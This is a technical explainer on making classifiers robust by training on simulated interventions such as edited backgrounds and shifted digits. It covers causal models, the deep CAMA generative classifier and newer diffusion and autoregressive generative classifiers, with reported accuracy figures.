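# Training on simulated interventions to make models robust to manipulated inputs

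## What it means to train on a simulated intervention

Training on simulated interventions is a method for making machine-learning models reliable when someone changes their inputs in ways that shouldn't matter. A classifier, for example, learns from examples that people have labelled to assign each input one of a fixed set of labels, and it can learn to rely on anything in those examples that predicts the label. If nearly every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, the classifier can learn to treat grass as evidence for "cow". *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022), a survey of the field, reproduces an example in which a commercial image tagger detects cows on an Alpine pasture, but its five most confident tags for a cow on a beach include "water" and "seashore" and no animal.

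Grass is a spurious attribute in this example, a feature that goes along with the label in the training data without determining it. One remedy is to create the missing examples by cutting out the cow, pasting it onto sand, and adding the new picture to the training set with the same label. The picture is a simulated intervention because it approximates what the camera would have recorded if the cow had stood on sand. With enough such pictures, the model should stop relying on landscapes. The more ambitious hope is that it will also withstand changes that weren't in the training set, and still do well on ordinary photographs. Researchers have tried the idea on handwritten digits, photographs, chest X-rays and sentences, and on language models and the reward models that score their answers.

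### The causes behind a picture

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows show which variables cause which. For a photograph of an animal, arrows run into the image X from the animal, the landscape and everything else that shaped the picture, such as the animal's pose. *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and Li, 2020) uses this idea to build a digit classifier called deep CAMA. The paper sorts the causes of an image by whether someone can tamper with them. Y is the label to predict, M, the manipulation variable, is a cause other than the label that someone can set, and Z holds the causes that no one can set. With handwritten digits, Z would be the writer's style and M a shift or rotation of the image. A manipulation is an intervention on M that leaves Y and Z unchanged, so the correct answer stays the same.

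In the training photographs, Y and M are correlated, though neither has to cause the other. *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (Ilse, Tomczak and Forré, 2020) attributes this to a hidden common cause, such as the country where the picture was taken. A photographer in Switzerland will take many pictures of cows and green pastures, but few of camels or deserts.

Suppose half of the photographs show cows and half camels, with 90% of the cows on grass and 90% of the camels on sand. Among the photographs that show sand, 10% contain a cow, so P(Y = cow | M = sand) = 0.10. The do-operator, written do(M = sand), sets the landscape to sand regardless of what normally determines it, as if someone had led every animal into a desert before photographing it. Half of the animals would still be cows, so P(Y = cow | do(M = sand)) = 0.50. On the graph, the intervention deletes only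 the arrow from country to landscape.

Collecting more photographs from the same places does not weaken the association between animal and landscape. About one in ten will show an unusual pairing, a cow on sand or a camel on grass, whether there are 1,000 photographs or a million. A larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the association. A classifier trained to maximize accuracy on such data should use the association, and Kaddour and colleagues call this reliance "a feature, not a bug". If someone assigns landscapes at random instead, unusual pairings make up half of the data and the landscape no longer helps identify the animal.

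A real intervention would mean walking a cow into a desert. Ilse and colleagues ask when editing the finished picture is just as good. Let f be the process that turns landscape features h_M and animal features h_Y into an image. Their condition is

aug(f(h_M, h_Y)) = f(do(h_M), h_Y).

In words, editing a picture must give the same result as intervening before it was taken. Rotations and changes of hue can meet this condition exactly when the intervention is on the camera's angle or the colour balance. Cutting and pasting meets it only roughly, since a pasted cow keeps the light and shadows of the old scene. According to the paper, nobody can check in practice whether an edit has reached every landscape feature. Recolouring a meadow, for example, leaves the texture of the grass. An edit may also distort the animal's image, but it still helps if it removes more of the misleading signal than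 of the useful one.

### Changing one thing about one example

Randomizing the landscape is an intervention on a whole population of pictures. A counterfactual example changes the landscape in a single photograph of a cow and keeps the other circumstances the same. Defining it requires a structural causal model, which adds an equation for each variable to the graph, along with a noise term for whatever the graph leaves out.

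Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020), in *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, made a dataset in which the equations are known. They took MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and let the thickness t of the strokes cause their brightness i:

i = 64 + 191 · σ(2t − 5 + 0.5ε).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and ε is random noise centred on zero. Thicker digits tend to be brighter. Suppose a digit has thickness 2 and brightness 136, and we want to know how it would have looked at thickness 3.

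1. Abduction: infer the hidden circumstances. A typical digit of thickness 2 has brightness 115. This one is brighter, and solving the equation gives ε = 1.
2. Action: set the variable. Replace whatever determined the thickness with t = 3.
3. Prediction: regenerate. Run the equations again with ε still at 1, which gives a brightness of 220, and redraw the same handwriting at the new thickness and brightness.

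Without the first step, the result is a sample from the intervention do(t = 3), a digit that could be anyone's, with thickness 3 and a random brightness around 204. An image editor that thickened the strokes but left the brightness at 136 would produce a digit that these equations almost never generate. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) still defines a counterfactual query by the same three steps, although newer systems carry them out with diffusion models, the kind of network behind most image generators.

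Nobody has the equations for real images, so a neural network has to learn them from data. In the simplest version of the model that Pawlowski and colleagues trained, the network predicts an average image for the old values and another for the new values. It then subtracts the old prediction from the new one and adds the difference to the original image to get the counterfactual, which preserves the original's fine detail. Because they had made the dataset themselves, they could compare the network's results with the true counterfactuals for digits two units thicker. The mean absolute pixel error was 17.6 with the correct graph, 31.8 when the graph lacked the arrow from thickness to brightness, and 41.6 when the image depended on neither thickness nor brightness. A wrong graph still produces an image, and for medical scans there is usually no true counterfactual to compare it with.

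Usage is looser than this definition. Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026) observe in *To do(x) or not to do(x)* that many papers on medical imaging use "counterfactual" for any edit that preserves the sample's identity, whether or not the edit is based on a causal model.

### How to make the example, and what to demand of the model

Altered training examples can be produced in two ways. A designer can pick a variable and set it, for example by turning every image by 60 degrees or putting every cow on sand. Adversarial augmentation instead searches many possible changes for one on which the current model fails, and repeats the search as the model improves (a min-max objective). Zhang and colleagues count the results of this search as interventions on M too, of a special kind that causes the model to fail. The two methods have the same causal status but differ in who or what selects the value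 of M.

The other decision is about the demand that training places on the model. It can ask only for the known label on each example, original or altered:

loss(f(x), y) + loss(f(x′), y).

Here f(x) is the model's output on the original and x′ is the altered version. Or it can add a penalty for treating the two differently:

loss(f(x), y) + loss(f(x′), y) + λ · ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖².

A larger λ penalises discrepancies more heavily. Training with this second requirement is invariance-based training, and the requirement may apply to the final output or to an internal representation. In the ideal case f(x) equals f(x′) for every value of M, a property that Kaddour and colleagues list as counterfactual invariance. Unlike label-only training, the penalty requires each altered example to be paired with its original. *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency*, a 2021 paper that penalises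 differences in the loss instead of the output, notes that such pairing is not always available.

The simplest form of training on simulated interventions changes a chosen variable and trains the model only on the labels. Adversarial augmentation instead searches for the changes the model handles worst, while invariance-based training also penalises differences between the model's outputs. The two can be combined. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Squared ℓ2 Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data*, compared all four combinations. On MNIST, with rotations of up to 60 degrees, a network trained without rotated digits classified 99.2% of upright digits correctly, but only 28.9% when each digit was tested at the worst of five angles. Adding digits rotated by a fixed 60 degrees, with labels only, raised worst-angle accuracy to 93.6%. But this network's outputs still differed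 considerably across angles. It scored 0.58 out of 1 on a test of how often a digit's nearest neighbours, measured by the model's output, are its own rotated copies. This suggests that a model can give the right answer at nearly every angle without having learned that the angle is irrelevant. Searching for the worst angle and also penalising differences raised worst-angle accuracy to 98.8% and the neighbour score to 0.93.

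The penalty can reduce accuracy on untouched images. In *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022) removed fine texture from images in CIFAR-10, another standard collection, made up of small colour photographs. Label-only training raised accuracy under the worst texture change from 38.3% to 76.5% and lowered accuracy on untouched images from 88.5% to 86.3%. Adding the squared penalty raised the first figure by about three more points, to 79.4%, but lowered the second by about four, to 82.0%.

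### Labels that change, and three scores

None of the interventions so far change the correct answer. *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization* (2022) states this requirement as P(y | x) = P(y | A(x)), where A is the edit, so the altered input must support each label exactly as strongly as the original did. An intervention on Y deliberately violates this requirement. For example, someone rewrites a favourable review just enough to make it unfavourable and gives it the new label. Zhang and colleagues exclude such changes from their definition of a manipulation because the true answer changes too, but they are useful for training. They isolate something the model should detect, whereas edits that preserve the label isolate something it should ignore. Penalising the model for giving different outputs on a label-changing pair would therefore teach it to ignore a change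 it should detect.

This can happen by accident. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using photographs of birds pasted onto land and water scenes, with a watermark as a second misleading cue. When he randomised the background, accuracy on the hardest combination of cues was 93.4%. It fell to 63.4% when he corrupted 5% of the training images by pasting in a bird of the other class and keeping the old label, a mistake an automatic editor might make. Randomising the watermark as well made training more tolerant of such errors. Even then, with 10% of the images corrupt, accuracy was lower with a same-output penalty (85.9%) than without it (96.9%), because the penalty also pushes the model to give the same output across corrupt pairs.

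Judging any of these methods requires three scores. In-distribution accuracy, also called clean accuracy, is accuracy on unmanipulated test data drawn from the same distribution as the original training data. The other two are accuracy under a seen manipulation, which is a kind of change included in the training examples, and accuracy under an unseen manipulation, which is a kind that was not included. Wang and colleagues' 2020 experiments included a version on CIFAR-10 that yields all three scores. Training covered only clockwise rotations, so counterclockwise rotations are unseen.

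| Training | Upright (in distribution) | 60° clockwise (seen) | 15° anticlockwise (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No turned images | 83.6% | 25.8% | 65.0% |
| Fixed turn, label only | 81.2% | 79.2% | 63.6% |
| Fixed turn, same-output penalty | 84.9% | 82.8% | 71.7% |
| Worst turn, label only | 74.7% | 86.3% | 45.7% |
| Worst turn, same-output penalty | 87.1% | 88.2% | 67.7% |

The first row is the baseline for the 60-degree column only, since no turn was seen there. Searching for the worst turn and training on labels gave the second-best result on the seen manipulation. On a slight turn the other way, it did 19 points worse than no treatment, a drop that the middle column alone does not show. At 60 degrees anticlockwise, however, the same network reached 34%, against 22% for the untreated one. The comparison between the rows is uneven because the search ranged over five angles from 0 to 60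 degrees, while the fixed method used only the two ends.

### Three cues, worked through

A calculation shows how such damage can arise even when every edit is perfect. Suppose an image belongs to one of two equally common classes, and three cues each point to one class or the other. The background matches the true label with probability 0.90, the lighting with 0.88 and the object's shape with 0.85, and the cues are independent given the label. We want the classifier to use shape.

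The best classifier weights each cue by its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and adds up the votes. The weights are 2.20 for background, 1.99 for lighting and 1.73 for shape. Any two together exceed the third, so the rule amounts to a majority vote. To find its accuracy, split the cases by the background. If the background matches, one match among the other two cues is enough, which has probability 1 − 0.12 × 0.15 = 0.982. If it does not, both of the others must match, with probability 0.88 × 0.85 = 0.748. In distribution that gives

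0.90 × 0.982 + 0.10 × 0.748 = 0.959.

Now reverse the background cue by swapping every background for the opposite kind. It matches 10% of the time, and accuracy is

0.10 × 0.982 + 0.90 × 0.748 = 0.771.

The same sum for reversed lighting is 0.12 × 0.985 + 0.88 × 0.765 = 0.791.

If we next train on data with randomised backgrounds, the background matches the label only half the time, so its log-odds are zero and the best classifier ignores it. Lighting has a larger weight than shape and decides the prediction whenever the two disagree, so the classifier in effect follows lighting alone. If we randomise the lighting as well, only shape remains for the classifier to use.

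| Training data | In distribution | Background reversed | Lighting reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.9% | 77.1% | 79.1% |
| Background randomised | 88% | 88% | 12% |
| Background and lighting randomised | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The middle row shows that one intervention can fix one weakness while worsening another and lowering in-distribution accuracy. Reversed backgrounds, the seen manipulation, no longer do any harm. But accuracy under reversed lighting, which is unseen, falls from 79.1% to 12%, and in-distribution accuracy drops by almost eight points. Reversed lighting does more harm than before because background and shape together used to outweigh the lighting on images where it was wrong, and shape alone cannot. The model in the last row is safe against both reversals but loses eleven points of in-distribution accuracy, because background and lighting did carry real information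 about the label.

The result is sensitive to small changes in the numbers. If shape had matched with probability 0.89, it would have outweighed lighting, and randomising the background alone would have produced a classifier with 89% in every column. The result also depends on how many images are edited. Randomising the background in only half of the training images leaves it matching 70% of the time overall, with a weight of 0.85. Background and shape together can then still outweigh lighting, so the classifier still follows the majority vote and all three scores stay the same. About 84% of the images would have to be edited before the rule changed. A same-output penalty works differently because it penalises any weight on the background, and a strong enough one would remove that weight even with only half of the images edited.

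Alavi proves the general version for linear models. Randomising a cue turns correct answers into errors on images where the cue matched the label and was needed to outweigh another, misleading cue. The worst combination of cues never gets worse, and it is enough to randomise cues until the intended cue outweighs all the remaining ones. His simulations are also consistent with the half-edited case, since only 35% of the predicted losses occurred when half of the inputs were edited.

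Deep networks behave similarly, to varying degrees. Alavi trained one to tell cats from dogs in images with four artificial cues, such as a coloured border, each agreeing with the label 95% of the time. On images where one cue agreed with the label and another, untreated cue disagreed, randomising the first cue lowered accuracy by 32.7 points on average. For the bird photographs, the network started from a model already trained on a large image collection. A network that already recognises birds well depends less on the cue being randomised, and randomising the background lowered accuracy by only 3.8 points on images with a misleading watermark.

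Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found that reducing a model's reliance on one misleading cue can increase its reliance on another, even when the method doesn't edit any images. They pasted cars onto urban or rural backgrounds beside an urban or rural object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Ordinary training reached 97.6% accuracy in distribution, which dropped by 15.3 points when only the background was unusual and 11.2 points when only the object was. A method that gives extra weight to the groups with the highest error, using labels for the background alone, cut the first drop to 4.2 points but raised the second to 26.9, and in-distribution accuracy fell to 96.0%. Their own method swaps both background and object, and trains a separate final layer for each kind of edit. It cut the drops to 2.1 and 2.7 points, with 96.7% accuracy in distribution, but it requires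 knowing both cues beforehand.

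## Recognising shifted digits with a model of the manipulation

The three-cue example showed in theory how training against one manipulation can weaken a classifier against another, and Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in practice with handwritten digits. They trained a network on ordinary MNIST digits, which sit in the middle of the image, and it did badly on digits shifted vertically or horizontally. Adding vertically shifted digits to the training set made the network more robust to vertical shifts, but it did worse on horizontal shifts than a network trained only on centred digits. Adding horizontally shifted digits harmed performance on vertical shifts in the same way.

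This network had four fully connected layers, with separate weights for each pixel, so a digit moved a few pixels to the right is an unfamiliar pattern. A plausible explanation for the damage is that vertical shifts make a pixel's row uninformative but leave its column as informative as before, so the network relies more heavily on columns.

Three experiments tested whether the harm was due to the choice of network or of manipulation. A wider network overfitted to the added shifts to a similar degree. With a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image and should therefore tolerate shifts better, training on vertical shifts clearly reduced accuracy on horizontal ones, but training on horizontal shifts made little difference to accuracy on vertical ones. The third experiment used whitening, which removes the correlations between pixels, instead of shifts.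 Adding whitened digits to the training set lowered accuracy on both kinds of shift.

Their remedy is deep CAMA ("deep causal manipulation augmented model"), a classifier with a separate internal variable for the manipulation. They claim that training it on manipulated examples makes it more robust "without sacrificing the generalization ability to unseen manipulations".

### A variable for the shift

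Most neural classifiers are discriminative, which means that they go straight from the image x to the probability of each label, p(y | x). Deep CAMA is a generative classifier. It models how each label produces an image and inverts this with Bayes' rule:

p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y) / p(x).

It also adds the other two groups of causes, the style Z and the manipulation M. As before, a valid manipulation changes M but not the digit or the handwriting.

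The definition is useful because of an assumption called modularity, under which an intervention changes the value of M but not the process that turns Y, Z and M into an image. A 3 in the corner comes from the same process as a 3 in the middle, with a different value of M. A model that has learned this process should therefore need only the new value of M to recognise the digit, whereas a discriminative network has no such value to change.

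Deep CAMA treats the three causes as independent:

p(x, y, z, m) = p(m) · p(z) · p(y) · p(x | y, z, m).

Y and M may not be independent in the training data. If one scanner had produced most of the 7s and shifted every image slightly to the left, for example, Y and M would be correlated. But whoever later shifts an image sets M without regard to the digit. This removes the arrow into M, so the factorised form is correct for the shifted images that the model must handle.

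An example with invented numbers shows how the extra variable m can help. Suppose that the only digits are 1 and 7, equally common, and that an image shows a 1 near the right edge. With m = 0, meaning no manipulation, the model gives this image a probability of 1 × 10⁻⁹ if it is a 1 and 3 × 10⁻⁹ if it is a 7. The image is very unlikely under either label, but Bayes' rule only compares the two, so the model gives 7 a probability of 75%. With m set to "shifted right", the probabilities of the image might be 4 × 10⁻⁴ for a 1 and 1 × 10⁻⁵ for a 7. The model then gives 1 a probability of 98%.

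In practice nobody tells the model what m is. M is a vector of 32 numbers without fixed meanings, and Z is one of 64. A second set of networks, the inference networks, estimates both from the image:

q(z, m | x, y) = q(m | x) · q(z | x, y, m).

The model estimates m from the image without using the label, so it can do this for a test image whose label is unknown. This is a simplification, because the label can provide information about the manipulation beyond what the image shows. For example, an image that looks like a 9 might be a 6 turned upside down, and someone who knew it was a 6 could infer the rotation.

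Three separate networks convert y, z and m into features, and a fourth merges the features and generates the image. The merging network is shallow and the other three are deeper, a choice that matters for fine-tuning.

### Training on clean and manipulated digits

For clean images, training fixes m at zero and makes the observed pairs of image and label as probable as possible. Since no arrow enters M in the model, setting m to zero has the same effect as conditioning on it. The probability of a pair still depends on the unknown style, and summing over every possible style is intractable, so the model maximises a lower bound instead:

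log p(x, y | do(m = 0)) ≥ E_q[ log ( p(x | y, z, m = 0) · p(y) · p(z) / q(z | x, y, m = 0) ) ].

E_q is the average over styles z drawn from the inference network. The bound holds because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. For example, an image with a known label might have two equally common possible styles, with a probability of 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other. Its overall probability is then 0.5, with a logarithm of −0.69. If the inference network assigns the two styles equal probability given the image, the bound is the average of log 0.9 and log 0.1, or −1.20. If it assigns them the correct probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, both ratios inside the logarithm equal 0.5 and the bound equals the image's log probability, −0.69. Raising the bound therefore improves both the model of images and the inferred style probabilities.

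For a manipulated image, the training procedure could set m to a known value. In the experiments it inferred m along with z. Writing B₀(x, y) for the bound above and B(x, y) for the corresponding bound with m inferred, the total to be maximised is

λ · (average of B₀ over clean images) + (1 − λ) · (average of B over manipulated images).

The weight λ sets the balance between clean and manipulated images. The only extra information the method requires is whether each training image is clean or manipulated. It doesn't need the direction or size of a shift or, unlike invariance-based training, pairs of original and altered images.

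To classify an image, the model draws one value of m from q(m | x). For each of the ten candidate labels, it then draws several styles and scores how well the label, those styles and that m explain the image. It converts the ten scores into probabilities. It must score each label separately, whereas a discriminative network produces all ten probabilities in a single forward pass.

M should learn to represent the shift rather than the digit because m is always zero on clean images, so the networks for Y and Z have to account for everything that distinguishes one centred digit from another. In the manipulated images, this leaves the shift for M to represent. The loss doesn't strictly prevent M from also carrying information about shape, so the separation needs checking. Zhang and colleagues fed shifted digits to the trained model, set m to zero and regenerated the images. The digits kept their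 identity and moved back to the centre.

The same argument explains why training on one shift should harm Deep CAMA less than an ordinary discriminative network. The discriminative network must fit shifted digits by changing the weights it uses to recognise all digits, whereas Deep CAMA can make much of the change in the part of the model that represents M, without changing how it represents the shape of a 3.

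### Learning the manipulation from unlabelled test images

No training set can cover every manipulation, and a network for M that has only met horizontal shifts may have a poor idea of how to draw a vertical one. The authors therefore let the model continue learning after deployment. Test-time fine-tuning takes manipulated test images without their labels and adjusts the model to make them more probable. The bound for an unlabelled image combines the bounds for all candidate labels:

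B(x) = log Σ_c exp B(x, y_c).

Training then maximises a weighted sum of this bound on the test images and the ordinary bound on the training images. It updates only the network that converts m into features and the network that infers m from an image. The networks for Y, for Z and for merging stay fixed, so the merging network is made shallow and the network for M deep so that more of what the model learns about manipulations is in the part that can still be adjusted.

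In the formula, each label influences the adjustment in proportion to its current probability, so if the model takes a displaced 1 for a 7, fine-tuning will at first push it towards explaining the image as a manipulated 7. Two things work against this. The networks that define a 1 and a 7 can't change, and a single account of the manipulation has to fit all the test images. A vertical shift explains thousands of displaced digits under their correct labels, while an account that turned 1s into 7s would probably fit the other digits badly. These are reasons to expect the method to work, but they don't guarantee that it will.

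After fine-tuning, vertical shifts are also no longer strictly unseen, because the model has trained on vertically shifted test digits, though without their labels. The ordinary network in the comparison did not train on vertically shifted digits.

### What happened to the shifted digits

Zhang and colleagues plot accuracy against the size of the shift. Accuracy falls as the shifts grow, so the findings are about which curves are higher than others.

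Deep CAMA trained only on clean digits, without fine-tuning, did slightly better than the ordinary network on vertical shifts and about as well on horizontal ones. Fine-tuning it on test digits with the same kind of shift clearly improved its performance. Fine-tuning on vertical shifts had practically no effect on its performance on horizontal ones, while fine-tuning on a mixture also improved robustness. By default, the model had access to half of the manipulated test images in these experiments, but 1% of them, about a hundred digits from MNIST's standard test set, was enough for it to learn the shift.

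In the augmentation experiments, adding vertically shifted digits to the training set made deep CAMA much more accurate on vertical shifts, even without fine-tuning. Adding horizontally shifted digits instead did not reduce its robustness to vertical shifts. The same was true with the directions swapped. Fine-tuning on the shift used in the test raised accuracy further in both cases, especially for large shifts.

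So the claim holds in a narrow sense. Augmentation helped against the seen shift and, unlike in the ordinary network, did not reduce robustness to the unseen one. But the large gains on a new shift came from fine-tuning on unlabelled examples of that shift. In an appendix, the authors explicitly say they do not claim that generative models are superior on unseen manipulations without fine-tuning, only that they are competitive.

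The comparison is also uneven because the ordinary network in the main experiments was fully connected, while deep CAMA uses convolutional layers both to read and to generate images. These layers may account for some of its advantage on shifts. Two other models with hidden variables but a discriminative design, a conditional variational autoencoder and a deep variational information bottleneck, came close to deep CAMA on vertical shifts when deep CAMA was not fine-tuned. The evidence for both the puzzle and the remedy comes from two kinds of shift in a single dataset of small greyscale digits.

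### Adversarial changes and colour photographs

Deep CAMA did better relative to its rivals on adversarial examples, which are images with small pixel changes calculated to make a classifier fail. One attack took a single step in the most damaging direction, and a stronger one took many steps. When trained on clean MNIST digits, deep CAMA was far more accurate than the ordinary network under both attacks. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy under attack by another 20 to 40 percentage points and left accuracy on clean digits unchanged. The two discriminative models with hidden variables did much worse under the many-step attack.

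The authors accept that these attacks may not be valid manipulations under the paper's own definition, and they list them among the cases that their design excludes. An attacker who chooses the change by looking at the label and the model makes M depend on Y, and a large enough change might turn one digit into another. The authors also measured accuracy on adversarial images before and after fine-tuning, which shows whether the model can recover from an attack, but not how the fine-tuned model would perform against an attacker who knew about the fine-tuning.

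The test on photographs used two CIFAR-10 classes, aeroplanes and frogs. Deep CAMA, trained with added random noise, classified 88.85% of the clean images correctly, while an ordinary convolutional network with twice as many channels reached 95.60%. Under attack, deep CAMA was the more accurate of the two, even before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning added another 5 to 8 points in most cases but failed against the largest many-step attack. The test was limited to two classes because fully generative classifiers built on variational autoencoders, as deep CAMA is, stayed below 50% on clean images from all ten CIFAR-10 classes.

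The task came from an earlier paper, *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2018), which introduced the "deep Bayes" classifier and tentatively concluded that generative classifiers are more robust. But stronger attacks in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) cut this classifier's accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Deep CAMA was not among the thirteen defences tested there, but it builds on deep Bayes, so its results under standard attacks call for the same caution.

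### Measurements with a known causal graph

A causal model should be most useful where the inputs are separate measurements with known causes. To predict Y from such data, it is enough to know its direct causes A, its effects X, and the co-parents C, which are the other causes of those effects. For example, Y could be an infection, A the patient's exposure to it, X the patient's temperature, and C a dose of a fever-reducing drug.

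A discriminative network takes A, X and C together and maps them to Y. The generic version of deep CAMA follows the arrows, predicting Y from A, and X from Y, C, Z and M. Leaving out Z and M, Bayes' rule gives

p(y | a, x, c) = p(y | a) · p(x | y, c) / Σ_y′ p(y′ | a) · p(x | y′, c).

This formula does not depend on how common each value of C is. If doctors began to prescribe higher doses, temperatures would fall, but a model that captured exactly how the drug and the infection affect temperature would still give the right probabilities. Such a model is hard to achieve because it must be accurate even at doses that were rare or absent in training.

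Zhang and colleagues lacked real data with a known causal graph, so they generated 1,000 records, with five classes, ten effects and five co-parents, and used 450 of them for training. They then shifted selected variables up or down the scale, as might happen when people rate pain by different standards. When they shifted the co-parents and let the effects change accordingly, the ordinary network's accuracy fell drastically, while deep CAMA's changed little. When they shifted the effects directly, deep CAMA was also much more robust, and fine-tuning improved its robustness further without reducing accuracy on clean data.

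They also gave the model wrong graphs. In one test they treated some of the effects of Y as co-parents. This lowered accuracy, but deep CAMA remained more robust than the ordinary network as long as the errors weren't too severe. In a harder test they swapped effects and co-parents. Performance stayed close to that of the correct model with one swapped pair, but became significantly worse with more. Since they generated the data from their own equations, these experiments show how much a mostly correct graph helps when every other assumption holds, but leave open how often anyone would have such a graph.

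### Larger generative models

Deep CAMA's most obvious weakness was its generator, and generators have improved greatly since 2020. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared deep CAMA with their own model, CausalDiff, on all ten classes of CIFAR-10. Deep CAMA classified 32.19% of clean images correctly and an average of 12.15% under three attacks. CausalDiff reached 90.23% and 86.39%, although it had not trained on any attacked images.

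CausalDiff replaces the variational autoencoder with a diffusion model, which learns to generate images by removing noise from them. It also divides the causes of an image differently from deep CAMA. One hidden vector holds the features that determine the label, and another holds everything else, such as fur colour and background. A penalty limits the information the two vectors share. At test time the model first cleans the image, then searches for the pair of vectors that best reproduces it, and classifies from the label vector alone.

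The causal structure accounts for only part of the improvement. A diffusion-based generative classifier without that structure, combined with a similar cleaning step, averaged 82.38% under the same attacks, four points less than CausalDiff. Without the cleaning step, CausalDiff averaged 81.77%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, CausalDiff was the most robust model in the comparison, at 56.25%. But it classified only 65.62% of clean images correctly, compared with 80.47% for the diffusion classifier with the similar cleaning step.

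Most recent generative classifiers leave out the causal variables and model p(x | y) directly. A diffusion classifier adds noise to an image, predicts that noise under each possible label, and picks the label with the smallest error. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained diffusion classifiers for images and, for text, a language model that generates comments one token at a time. They compared these models with ordinary classifiers on five standard datasets whose test data differ from the training data. They did not edit any images or give the models any information about the misleading cues.

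| Dataset and what changes | Ordinary, in distribution | Generative, in distribution | Ordinary, after the change | Generative, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: bird on the unusual background | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA: hair colour that is rare for the person's gender | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17: tissue from a new hospital | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
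| FMoW: satellite images from later years, worst region | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments: toxic comments, worst group | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

The generative models did better than the ordinary ones after every change, and on three of the five datasets they were also better in distribution. On the comments, they were more robust but almost eleven points less accurate in distribution. All the image models were trained from scratch, which puts the ordinary ones at a disadvantage. Alavi's network, which started from a pretrained model and was trained on randomised backgrounds, reached 93.4% on the hardest combination in a similar bird task. Simulated interventions may therefore work better for someone who knows the cue and can edit it, while the generative approach is attractive when nobody knows the cue.

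To explain the advantage, Li and colleagues argue that once an ordinary classifier can fit most of its training examples with a shortcut, it learns almost nothing more from them, whereas a generative model still has to account for the rest of the input. On the comments, the training signal from typical examples quickly vanished in the ordinary model but persisted in the generative one. The ordinary model's worst-group accuracy stayed at about 35% even when it also learned to generate comments without conditioning on the label, so general practice at modelling text was evidently not enough. The generative classifier with the same architecture reached 61.4%.

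A generative classifier gives the most weight to whichever feature is most consistent given the label, so its advantage holds only when that is the feature one wants. In a simulation with one reliable feature, one misleading feature that was right 90% of the time and over a thousand features of pure noise, a simple generative classifier gave the misleading feature almost no weight after 16 examples. Logistic regression, its discriminative counterpart, needed thousands of examples to do the same. But when the reliable feature was made four times as variable, the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression both in and out of distribution. In the three-cue example, where background was more reliable than shape, a perfect generative classifier would get the same log-odds weights from Bayes' rule as the discriminative one, and fail on the same images.

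Researchers disagree about whether the robustness comes from modelling p(x | y). Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, built a classifier from a generator that turns an image into discrete tokens and predicts them from coarse to fine. On a hundred classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it scored 89.3%, compared with 90.3% for a diffusion classifier and 94.2% for the best ordinary network. On sketches of the same kinds of object, its score fell to 34.0%, while the diffusion classifier scored 53.7% and the ordinary networks scored between 43.8% and 55.2%. Chen and colleagues inferred that diffusion classifiers are probably robust because they are trained on noisy images.

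Newer results make that explanation less likely. In *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification*, Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk (2026) also used a token-based generator, but theirs can predict the parts of an image in any order. They averaged its scores over 20 random orders. The table compares their largest model with DINOv2, a strong discriminative model. The test sets of renditions and of photographs chosen because classifiers fail on them cover 200 ImageNet classes, and the other test sets cover all 1,000.

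| Test images | Any-order generative classifier | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 81.3% | 82.7% |
| Drawings, cartoons and other renditions | 53.0% | 48.6% |
| Sketches | 45.9% | 35.4% |
| Added random noise | 65.2% | 50.0% |
| JPEG compression | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Photographs chosen because classifiers fail on them | 23.3% | 34.5% |

The training did include slight noise, but removing it when training a smaller version of the model barely changed accuracy on renditions and sketches. Averaging over orders mattered much more, raising the smaller model's accuracy on renditions from 35.1% with one random order to 46.9% with twenty. Sudakov and colleagues found that a score from a single order depends on a few parts of the object, while the average uses more of its shape.

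Their results are also a reason not to read too much into any single comparison. On tissue from a new hospital, where Li and colleagues had found a large advantage for diffusion, the larger of two diffusion classifiers scored 52.5%, an ordinary network 53.8%, and the any-order model 76.3%. The two studies used different architectures for both kinds of classifier, and architecture evidently matters as much as the choice between generative and discriminative training.

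The computation required remains an obstacle. An ordinary classifier needs one evaluation per image. A diffusion classifier may need 250 per label, or 250,000 for an image with a thousand possible labels, unless it discards unlikely labels early. The any-order model needs 20 per label, or 20,000 for the same image, and in practice runs up to 25 times faster than diffusion.

Modelling the whole image can also make a classifier vulnerable to changes in the background. In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) turned Stable Diffusion 2, a general image generator, into a classifier without further training and compared it with OpenCLIP, a discriminative model that matches images to captions and uses the same text encoder. On 20 ImageNet classes, changing the colour of the background lowered the diffusion classifier's accuracy from 91.4% to 76.8%, and changing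 the texture lowered it to 72.4%. OpenCLIP's accuracy fell less, from 97.5% to 92.0% and 90.1% respectively. The diffusion classifier was better only at attaching a property such as colour to the right object when a picture contained two.

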